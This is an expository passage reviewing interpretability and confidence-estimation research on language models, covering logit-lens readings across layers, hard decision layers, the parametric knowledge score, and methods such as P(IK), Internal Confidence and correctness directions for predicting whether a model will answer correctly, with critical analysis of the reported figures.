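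### How far to trust the readings

A lens reading does not reliably predict the model's final answer. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that leads at layer 10 and may rely on information that never appears among the top tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens, like a probe, shows what one can recover from a hidden state rather than what the model uses.

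In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories that ended in a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", leaving the model to fill in the relation. On the longest stories, the lens's top token in Phi-4-Reasoning was the right relation up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the last layer, where it was often a fill-in blank, "___". The researchers suspect this happened because they had left out the model's usual chat format.

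The tokens a model appears to favour in its early layers depend greatly on the lens used to decode them. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B as they continued passages from Wikipedia. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in English text, such as "the", compared with about a third of its final predictions. Later layers replaced around 80% of these early top tokens. With the plain logit lens, the top tokens in the early layers were mostly rare ones, probably because it decodes those layers badly. To check whether the tuned lens merely favours common words, the researchers retrained it so that "the" counted a thousand times less, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers.

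A further limit is that the lens reads one token at a time, so "Adam Smith" and "Adam Levine" look the same at the first token. *TRACE* (2026) scores whole candidate answers instead. It appends the candidate to the prompt, reads the lens probability of each of the candidate's $m$ tokens at layer $\ell$, and averages the logarithms:

$$s_\ell(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_\ell(v_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is the candidate's $t$-th token, and $p_\ell(v_t)$ is its probability given the prompt and the candidate's earlier tokens. This separates Smith from Levine, but averaging favours names whose endings are easy to predict. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.30 scores −1.20. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.95 scores higher, at −0.83, although its total probability is lower, at 0.19.

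### The hard decision layer

In some models, the eventual answer takes the lead very abruptly. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, studied this in four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 100 random questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, reduced each question to four options, and ended the prompt just before the letter of the answer. At every layer they ranked the four letters with the logit lens. They then took the letter that the model finally chose for each question and averaged its rank over the dataset. The hard decision layer is the one where this average, $\bar r_\ell$, falls most steeply:

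$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_\ell \left[\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_\ell\right]$$

(The paper's printed formula reverses the subtraction, which would pick the steepest rise, but it is clear from the text that the steepest fall is intended.) The results below are for CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions. "Rank" is the average rank of the letter finally chosen, just before and at the hard decision layer.

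| Model | Dataset | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.42 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | SuperGPQA | 25 of 36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 2.22 → 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2.54 → 1.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SuperGPQA | 23 of 32 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2.11 → 1.58 |
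| Granite-3.3-2B | CommonsenseQA | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 2.45 → 1.73 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | SuperGPQA | 33 of 40 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 2.12 → 1.74 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.97 → 1.36 |
| Mistral-7B | SuperGPQA | 20 of 32 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 2.08 → 1.50 |

The clearest case is Qwen on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy jumps from 0.26, about chance, to 0.87 at layer 25 and then stays there. The paper's captions disagree on whether such figures describe the layers next to the jump or averages over all layers before and after it. The term "hard decision layer" fits the other models less well. Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rises by another 0.17 after its hard decision layer, so the leading letter must still change on many questions. With 100 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

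On the other two datasets, each model's hard decision layer was the same as on CommonsenseQA. Fine-tuning did not change this layer for Qwen or Llama, except on SuperGPQA, where Llama's moved from 23 to 18, the same layer as on the other datasets.

This stability is why the hard decision layer can't separate known from unknown questions. It is one number for each model and dataset, so it can't rank one question above another. The Qwen results also leave little room for differences between questions. On SuperGPQA, an average rank of 1.05 over 100 questions means that Qwen's final choice already ranked first at layer 25 on at least 95 of them. Qwen got 59 of the 100 wrong, so at least 54 of its wrong answers already ranked first at that layer. On CommonsenseQA it was right more than twice as often, and the jump came at the same layer.

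The layer may also depend more on the answer's label than on its content. On QASC, a set of science questions, Qwen's accuracy with roman numerals as labels was 0.57 at layer 25 and 0.77 at the end. With letters, it was 0.70 and 0.72. Gupta and colleagues found similar evidence in their multiple-choice tests. Models first moved the valid labels to the top of the ranking, typically in the first half of the layers, and only later chose between them. Before that choice, the top-ranked label changed repeatedly, with some bias towards "A".

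Gupta and colleagues confirmed the two phases without using a lens. They copied hidden states from a task whose answers are "positive" and "negative" into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied at a late layer.

### Open questions

The answer also appears suddenly in closed-book questions, which usually have no labels. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models 2,256 questions such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" There were only 62 possible answers, so many questions shared an answer. At each layer, Rana averaged the hidden states for the questions that a model gave the same answer to, right or wrong. For questions about other subjects, Rana then counted how often the hidden state was closest to the average for the model's answer.

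| Model | Layer of the jump | Share just before | Share at the jump | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 35% | 74% | 86% |

This method doesn't depend on the output vocabulary. Removing every direction that the models use to write the 62 answer names barely changed the results. An average built from questions about people's citizenship also worked for questions about towns and films.

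Interventions suggest that the models use this information. For questions the model answered wrongly, Rana shifted the hidden state from the average for the wrong answer to the average for the right one. At layers before the jump, this corrected at most 1% of the answers. Nine tenths of the way through the layers, it corrected 83 to 97%, compared with 2 to 4% for random shifts of the same size. Rana acknowledges that shifts this late are large and may simply write the answer into the output. Smaller shifts provide better evidence. Soon after the jump, a shift of 6 to 8% of the hidden state's length corrected 4 to 16% of answers, while one of about the same size before the jump corrected almost none.

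The layer at which a model "commits" therefore depends on the measure. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is layer 15 by Rana's averages and mostly layer 18 by the ranking of letters. For its predecessor Llama3-8B, which also has 32 layers, Gupta and colleagues found that correct one-token answers first reached the top of the tuned lens's ranking around layer 20 on average, and the first tokens of longer answers around layer 25. Differences in questions and prompts explain part of the spread, but an answer can also be recognizable in the hidden state before it ranks first among all tokens in the vocabulary. Agarwal similarly found that information is available before it controls the output.

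Gupta and colleagues' measurements of longer answers also support treating the first token as the step where the model commits to an answer. For correct three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top-ranked prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

### Do uncertain answers settle later?

Prediction depth measured for each question, unlike a layer fixed for each model, could in principle separate questions a model knows from those it doesn't. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, using the tuned lens on five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and 11 multiple-choice datasets. They treated wrong answers as uncertain, a crude proxy that counts confident mistakes as uncertainty.

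On average, the probability of the eventual answer rose sharply at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, and prediction depths had similar distributions. For each model and dataset, including some variants, the researchers computed the correlation between being wrong and settling late. In the paper's table, 81 of the 85 correlations were positive, so wrong answers tended to settle later, but 58 were below 0.3. (The text gives different shares, 97% positive and 80% below 0.3.) A correlation of 0.3 means that prediction depth accounts for 9% of the variation in correctness. The highest correlation was 0.48, for Mistral-7B on SciQ, a set of science questions, and the lowest was −0.17, for the same model on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ.

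The more consistent difference was that wrong answers had a lower probability than right ones after the sharp rise. This difference remains in the output, so finding it doesn't require a lens.

Kim and colleagues suggest that more competent models might adapt their depth more to uncertainty. Their evidence is that the gap in prediction depth between right and wrong answers was larger on datasets where a model did better. This trend was significant in two of the five models and nearly so in a third (p = 0.06). The two largest models did not show it. The trend also compares datasets within a model, so it is weak evidence about what happens as models improve.

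Difficulty may matter more when the model has to reason. In the family stories, difficulty depends on the number of relations to combine, from 2 to 10. Curth and colleagues found that in most of the smaller models, the right answer began to emerge at the same layer for short and long chains. In several of the larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it emerged several layers earlier for short chains. This shows that some models need more layers for longer inferences. Because the stories contain all the necessary facts, they don't test whether models also need more layers for facts they barely know.

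False recall may also follow a different path from correct recall. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a multi-token answer took more layers to emerge than a one-token answer when the answers were correct, but not when they were wrong. They suggest that starting a false name takes less computation than starting the right one, but they didn't test this or try to use it to detect errors. The comparison also relied on another model, Gemini 2.5, to decide which wrong replies stated a fact and where the fact ended.

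### What the parametric knowledge score measures

All these readings describe the hidden state after a whole layer. The parametric knowledge score (PKS) isolates the feed-forward part of the layer. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *ReDeEP* for a different problem, detecting when a model is given a correct document but writes something the document doesn't support. They reasoned that feed-forward layers store facts, so the change such a layer makes should show how much stored knowledge it adds.

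The calculation for one output token at one layer has four steps. Take the hidden state after attention has added its part but before the feed-forward layer has, and turn it into a probability distribution $p$ with the logit lens and softmax. Do the same after the feed-forward layer to get $q$. Average the two distributions to get $m = (p+q)/2$. Then compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average distance of $p$ and $q$ from $m$:

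$$\text{PKS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

With natural logarithms, the score is in nats and runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, when they don't overlap at all. To score a whole response, Sun and colleagues average the score over its tokens.

Suppose a feed-forward layer moves Honolulu and Chicago from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1). Then $m$ is (0.7, 0.3), and

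$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.3}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.9\log\tfrac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.3}\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(0.087 + 0.116) \approx 0.10$$

If the layer favours Chicago instead and moves the pair to (0.1, 0.9), the score is again 0.10, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is true. A layer that moves the pair from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) erases the model's preference but also scores 0.10, because swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't change the score. Reversing a preference, from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), scores 0.37. A layer that leaves (0.9, 0.1) unchanged scores 0, however committed the model is. All these scores would be the same if the two tokens were "United" and "USA", which begin the same answer, instead of two different cities.

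PKS therefore measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the next-token distribution, as read through the logit lens. It does not measure how much the model knows or how firmly it favours an answer. It also misses much of the recall process that Geva and colleagues described, because it leaves out attention and what the feed-forward layers compute at the subject's token. Sun and colleagues call their metrics intuitive proxies that may not be exact.

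They analysed responses that Llama-2-7B-chat based on supplied documents, and found higher scores in the later layers when the response contained unsupported statements. The differences were so small that the plot multiplies them by ten million. Amplifying the feed-forward layers most closely linked to such statements reduced the probability of truthful responses more than amplifying other feed-forward layers did. They interpret this as evidence that stored knowledge can crowd out the document. Closed-book answering involves no document, so a high score might mean something else there.

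### Predicting correctness from the layers

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) applied PKS to closed-book answers and expected the opposite, that a model would be more confident when it used more parametric knowledge. They compared PKS with other measures in six instruction-tuned models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, using open questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The TriviaQA set had 6,557 questions according to the main text and 11,683 according to an appendix, and they held back a fifth for testing. They trained the MMLU classifiers on 14,042 questions and tested them on 1,531 others.

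The researchers trained random forests, each combining the votes of 300 decision trees, to predict whether an answer was correct. One forest used logit-lens readings from all layers: entropy, the rank and cross-entropy of the token the model produced, and whether that token was among the most likely tokens that together hold 50, 90, 95 or 99% of the probability. Another used the PKS values from all layers. The others each used the raw hidden state at the first answer token from a single layer.

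They compared the forests with the majority-class baseline and with a prompting baseline, in which the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100, either after answering or without answering at all. The tables show the version after answering. These are the results for TriviaQA:

| Model | Majority, accuracy | Prompting, accuracy | Logit lens, accuracy | PKS, accuracy | Prompting, AUROC | Logit lens, AUROC | PKS, AUROC |
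|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.699 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.729 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.591 | 0.599 | 0.779 | 0.725 | 0.512 | 0.847 | 0.768 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.621 | 0.634 | 0.776 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.835 | 0.743 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.735 | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.743 | 0.592 | 0.747 | 0.723 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.567 | 0.727 | 0.751 | 0.650 | 0.736 | 0.826 | 0.715 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.565 | 0.652 | 0.729 | 0.695 | 0.687 | 0.812 | 0.752 |

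And these are the results for MMLU, where PKS for Llama 2 13B was too expensive to compute:

| Model | Majority, accuracy | Prompting, accuracy | Logit lens, accuracy | PKS, accuracy | Prompting, AUROC | Logit lens, AUROC | PKS, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.604 | 0.603 | 0.705 | 0.605 | 0.590 | 0.798 | 0.537 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.538 | 0.497 | 0.692 | – | 0.501 | 0.771 | – |
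| Llama 2 7B | 0.548 | 0.547 | 0.699 | 0.543 | 0.560 | 0.767 | 0.543 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.769 | 0.705 | 0.557 | 0.843 | 0.555 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.815 | 0.691 | 0.562 | 0.939 | 0.541 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0.673 | 0.618 | 0.629 | 0.711 | 0.538 |

The logit-lens accuracies on TriviaQA are all between 0.73 and 0.78, but the majority baseline differs between models. Llama 2 13B's accuracy of 0.779 is 19 points above its baseline, while Gemma's 0.774 is only 4 points above its own.

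Liu and colleagues write that prompting barely beats the majority baseline, which is true on MMLU and for both Llama 2 models on TriviaQA. But on TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B's own confidence rating has the highest accuracy of any method for that model, and its AUROC is only 0.007 below that of the logit lens. Gemma also comes close to the logit lens on TriviaQA when it rates its confidence without answering, with an AUROC of 0.742 against 0.747. Reading the layers therefore clearly improves on prompting for some models, but for others it works about as well as asking the model how confident it is.

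PKS predicts correctness reasonably well on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77, though it trails the logit lens in every model. On MMLU its AUROC falls to between 0.54 and 0.56, and its accuracy is no better than the majority baseline. The logit-lens features still predict correctness on MMLU, so the layers do contain information about it, but PKS, which measures how much the feed-forward layers rewrite, doesn't capture that information.

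The TriviaQA result also doesn't confirm that using more parametric knowledge goes with being right. A random forest can learn that a high score at one layer predicts a correct answer and that a high score at another predicts an error. An AUROC of 0.75 therefore shows that the scores help predict correctness, but not whether higher scores go with correct answers. The scores might also reflect the kind of answer. For example, if feed-forward layers rewrite the distribution differently for names and numbers, and the model gets one kind wrong more often, PKS would predict errors without measuring knowledge. Every MMLU answer is a single letter, which would remove this clue and could explain the drop, but the study doesn't test this.

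Liu and colleagues describe the raw hidden states as nearly as good as the logit-lens features. On TriviaQA the accuracies are close, averaging 0.74 for the hidden states and 0.77 for the logit-lens features, but the hidden states' AUROC is 0.05 to 0.22 lower. On MMLU their AUROC is lower in five of the six models. The abstract reports that the first answer token predicts correctness with about 75% accuracy, which should be compared with the majority baseline's average of 63% on TriviaQA and 62% on MMLU.

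In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues subtracted a rescaled PKS from a measure of how closely the answer follows a supplied document. The resulting score was higher for a correct document than for a falsified one in 79% of cases, while the model's own confidence ratings were higher for the correct document in about 20%. Ties counted as failures, which may explain why the ratings fell so far below chance.

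### How much the earlier layers add

The final layer's distribution is simply the model's output, so the practical value of the other layers depends on what they add to it.

Liu and colleagues found that in all six models, the forests relied most on the entropy and cross-entropy of the final layer, and that features from roughly the last five layers mattered more than earlier ones. But a forest trained on all the layers before the final one did better in every model than a forest trained on the final layer alone. It also did about as well as a forest trained on all the layers, which suggests that the final layer adds little to the earlier ones.

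That comparison is uneven, because the forest for the earlier layers received dozens of times as many inputs. Also, if the model always emits its most probable token, the only useful features from the final layer are entropy and cross-entropy, since the token's rank is always 1 and it is always among the likeliest. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed how much results can change when a few dozen output logits replace the top two, but Liu and colleagues did not include such a baseline. The "earlier layers" also include the second-to-last, whose distribution is often close to the output distribution.

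The last few layers may lose information about confidence because they correct for overconfidence. In almost all the models that Curth and colleagues tested, the total probability of the family relations peaked before the end and then dipped, while entropy fell and then rose again. They suggest that the final layers may improve calibration, and cite earlier work on factual recall that attributed an "anti-overconfidence" effect to the last layer. If the final layers lower confidence in a similar way for every answer, the layers just before them might better separate high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, but none of these studies tested that directly.

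Rana's data allow a fairer comparison on a related task. Some wrong answers were near misses, meaning that the model picked the right option when it saw the same question as multiple choice. To separate these from other errors, Rana ranked the candidate answers by how close their averages were to the hidden state, at the layer of the jump, and noted the rank of the right answer. The AUROC was 0.75 to 0.82. Ranking the candidates by their output probabilities gave 0.77 to 0.82. The intermediate layer therefore had the information early, but the output had kept it. What had lost it was the average log-probability of the model's reply, at 0.49 to 0.66. (Both rankings require the right answer, so neither could serve as a warning.)

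For closed-book confidence, the fair comparison for a lens is a good summary of the output distribution, such as Gabriel and Wang's first-token score. That score required no training, and its mean AUROC of 0.820 on PopQA and TriviaQA falls within the 0.75 to 0.85 range of the logit-lens forests on TriviaQA. The models and questions differ, so these results don't settle which method is better.

Liu and colleagues trained a forest on each layer separately and found that even very early layers predicted correctness on TriviaQA about as well as later ones. This result is hard to attribute to commitment, because measurements by Rana and by Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has usually not yet arrived at an answer at that depth. The early readings may instead reflect the question, such as its topic or how obscure its wording is. A prompt-only baseline like Kazei's would help to separate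 the two explanations, but Liu and colleagues did not include one.

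## Predicting from the question alone whether the model will be right

Some scores use only the question to estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, before it generates any of its reply. Such an estimate takes little compute, and a system could use it to decide when to look something up instead of trusting the model.

The chance of being right is not the same thing as commitment. Suppose a model that gets the Obama question many times says "Chicago" 90% of the time and "Honolulu" 8%. If $p(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^*$ is the right answer, then

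$$\text{commitment} = \max_a\, p(a \mid q), \qquad \text{chance of being right} = p(a^* \mid q)$$

Here the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.08. A model that wavers evenly between the two cities is less committed but about six times as likely to be right. Only the second quantity depends on the truth, so nobody can compute it from the model's answer probabilities alone. One has to grade the model on many questions and learn which ones it tends to get right, or else ask the model. (Under greedy decoding, the true value is 1 or 0, and anything in between reflects the observer's uncertainty.)

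*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows why it matters to distinguish a model's chance of being right from its commitment to an answer. Sadeghi and Becker collected one greedy and five sampled answers to each of 4,000 PopQA questions from each of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Among the questions where all six answers were wrong, they classified errors as uncertain if at most two samples repeated the greedy answer and confident if at least four did. Judging by the six answers, the chance of being right was close to zero in both groups. But when they pushed the hidden states in a direction associated with "unknown", the models' abstention rate rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on the uncertain errors and only 2 to 5 points on the confident ones.

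### P(True) and P(IK)

The modern work starts with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They studied models with up to 52 billion parameters and defined two scores that are easy to confuse.

P(True) is a score for one particular answer, not for the question alone. The model answers the question, and a second prompt then shows it that answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). Without worked examples, the scores mostly stayed near 0.5 and were poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, especially for short answers.

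P(IK), short for "I know", is. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model that gives one number at the last token of the question. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1, which means drawing tokens according to the model's own probabilities. If 20 of the 30 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The loss for a prediction $p$ on those 30 copies is

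$$-20\log p - 10\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 20/30$. Training therefore pulls the prediction towards the share of correct samples. It also changed all of the model's weights, so P(IK) is partly a product of the training and not a pure reading of the original model.

A high share of correct samples doesn't always show that a model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues give a counterexample, which they credit to Owain Evans. A model asked to name a composite number up to 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked a number in that range at random.

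The harder test was whether P(IK) still predicted correctness on tasks it hadn't been trained on. The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model after training on TriviaQA alone and after training on the first four tasks listed. LAMBADA requires the model to supply the last word of a passage, and GSM8K contains school math word problems. The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better, and a constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25.

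| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained score ranked questions even better than on trivia, but its Brier score was worse. The ranking carried over and the numbers didn't. On LAMBADA the predictions were low across the board, and the result was much worse than saying 0.5 every time. (The GSM8K Brier scores look better than they should, because the model got most of those questions wrong and a low prediction was nearly always safe.)

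P(IK) also depends on other text in the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. P(IK) therefore estimates the model's chance of success given the whole prompt, and is informative about parametric knowledge only when the prompt contains nothing that helps answer the question.

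### Internal Confidence

Training a score requires graded answers. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, avoid this by asking the model directly. Their prompt contains the question and tells the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer accurately. The model never actually replies. Instead, they take the logits $z$ for the two words and compute

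$$P(\text{Yes} \mid h) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the last token and last layer. With logits of 2 and 1, for instance, the result is 0.73. All other words drop out, however probable they are.

One can apply the same formula to any hidden state, as the logit lens does, which gives a value for every token $n$ and layer $l$. Internal Confidence is their weighted average:

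$$\text{IC} = \sum_{n}\sum_{l} w_n^{(l)}\, P\!\left(\text{Yes} \mid h_n^{(l)}\right)$$

The weights fall off with distance from a chosen centre, which by default is the last token and last layer. Along each of the two dimensions, position $j$ gets the weight

$$\delta_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha (i-j)^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\alpha (i-k)^2}}$$

where $i$ is the centre. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, and it is worth working out what that does. The last layer gets a weight of 0.72, the one before it 0.27, and the one before that 0.01. The tokens get the same weights, and multiplying the two sets gives the weight of each combination. The last token at the last layer then counts for 52% of the total, and the last two tokens at the last two layers together for 97%. So although the formula covers all layers and tokens, Internal Confidence is really a slightly blurred version of the final reading. (On the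 paper's own measure of how concentrated the weights are, it reports about 0.7 for this setting, where the formula gives 0.86, so the weights in the experiments may have been a little more spread out.)

The table compares the reading at the last token and layer, the plain average of all readings, and Internal Confidence. The models are Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. SciQ is the set of science questions.

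| Model | Dataset | AUROC, last reading | AUROC, plain average | AUROC, Internal Confidence | ECE, last reading | ECE, plain average | ECE, Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.8B | TriviaQA | 0.649 | 0.641 | 0.647 | 0.054 | 0.170 | 0.079 |
| Phi-3.8B | SciQ | 0.613 | 0.575 | 0.607 | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.104 |
| Phi-3.8B | GSM8K | 0.533 | 0.505 | 0.539 | 0.113 | 0.254 | 0.199 |
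| Llama-8B | TriviaQA | 0.554 | 0.659 | 0.687 | 0.317 | 0.126 | 0.254 |
| Llama-8B | SciQ | 0.584 | 0.579 | 0.581 | 0.237 | 0.204 | 0.167 |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 0.526 | 0.613 | 0.657 | 0.119 | 0.335 | 0.031 |
| Qwen-14B | TriviaQA | 0.678 | 0.670 | 0.719 | 0.303 | 0.035 | 0.265 |
| Qwen-14B | SciQ | 0.600 | 0.595 | 0.626 | 0.241 | 0.146 | 0.182 |
| Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 0.550 | 0.640 | 0.668 | 0.064 | 0.324 | 0.057 |

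Weighted averaging raised the AUROC by 0.12 to 0.13 in three cases: Llama on TriviaQA and GSM8K, and Qwen on GSM8K. In all three, the last reading alone was close to chance, which left a lot of room for improvement. Qwen gained 0.03 to 0.04 on the other two datasets. For Phi on every dataset, and for Llama on SciQ, the difference was under 0.01 in either direction. Model size may partly explain these differences, but Phi also had two worked examples in its prompt and the other models had none, so this comparison doesn't show whether size matters.

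If nearly all the weight is on four readings, the large gains must come from just before the end. That fits Chen and colleagues' map of the individual readings for Llama on GSM8K, where the best one was at layer 27 of 32 and not at the last token. However, the best position tended to be near the end for the two factual datasets and was lower for GSM8K. Finding the best position requires graded answers, which the method is meant to avoid.

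Internal Confidence had a lower ECE than the last reading for Llama and Qwen but a higher one for Phi on all three datasets, so the table doesn't support the paper's description of it as consistently better calibrated. A low ECE also means little on its own. One baseline, the similarity between hidden states at different layers, had an ECE of 0.003 for Phi on TriviaQA but an AUROC of 0.487.

Scores computed after the model answers usually predict correctness better than scores computed from the question alone. With Qwen on TriviaQA, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.769 and took 2.5 seconds, while Internal Confidence, which uses only the question, had an AUROC of 0.719 and took 0.2 seconds. On GSM8K, where answers are long, the AUROCs were closer, at 0.685 and 0.668, and the times were 25 seconds and 0.3 seconds. Predicting from the question alone is therefore easier to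 justify for long reasoning than for short factual answers.

A model can also systematically misjudge its abilities. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, the AUROC of Phi's last reading was 0.396, so its "yes" tended to be stronger for questions it went on to get wrong. Chen and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.564 by moving the centre to layer 9, but they needed 100 graded questions to find that layer.

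### A direction in the hidden state

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, don't ask the model anything. They run it on a question, save the hidden state at the last token, and then let it answer. After grading many answers, they average the hidden states for the questions the model got right ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and for those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The line from one average to the other is the correctness direction:

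$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The score for a new question is how far its hidden state lies along that line, counted from the midpoint $\mu$ between the averages:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A positive score means the question falls on the same side as the questions the model answered correctly. Because the score is a distance rather than a probability, it can be evaluated with AUROC but not ECE.

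They computed the direction from TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied it unchanged to questions about the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, and the winners of Olympic medals, as well as to simple sums and GSM8K. The main baseline was a classifier trained on the same TriviaQA results, but with a text embedding of the question as input instead of the model's hidden states. The embedding is a list of 3,072 numbers, produced by a separate OpenAI model, that represents the question's meaning. Each cell in the table gives the direction's AUROC first and the text embedding's second.

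| Model | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Sums | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 / 0.852 | 0.722 / 0.630 | 0.732 / 0.663 | 0.858 / 0.528 | 0.680 / 0.623 | 0.534 / 0.558 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 / 0.759 | 0.708 / 0.583 | 0.880 / 0.672 | 0.835 / 0.449 | 0.770 / 0.568 | 0.499 / 0.573 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 / 0.807 | 0.800 / 0.723 | 0.842 / 0.708 | 0.837 / 0.400 | 0.586 / 0.622 | 0.601 / 0.584 |
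| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.735 / 0.790 | 0.825 / 0.709 | 0.879 / 0.663 | 0.847 / 0.337 | 0.638 / 0.601 | 0.552 / 0.576 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 / 0.846 | 0.760 / 0.673 | 0.880 / 0.710 | 0.782 / 0.493 | 0.645 / 0.638 | 0.579 / 0.559 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 / 0.789 | 0.680 / 0.623 | 0.840 / 0.682 | 0.844 / 0.454 | 0.670 / 0.626 | 0.578 / 0.598 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text embedding won for five of the six models. On other factual questions the direction did better in almost every case, often by a wide margin. The models' own stated confidence was usually weaker, though Llama 3.3 70B's reached 0.913 on sums and beat both. (The text of the paper gives somewhat different margins from its table, and describes the direction as the best method on the medal questions throughout, which isn't true for Qwen.)

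In mathematics, the trivia direction worked well on simple sums, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86, but failed on word problems, where the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed a direction from GSM8K, a set of word problems, it predicted success on GSM8K reasonably well. The hidden states therefore contain information that helps predict success on word problems, but it lies along a different direction. The directions from the smaller datasets were also mostly at right angles to one another, except those for people and cities.

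Few examples were needed to find a usable direction. About 160 questions gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as all 48,540.

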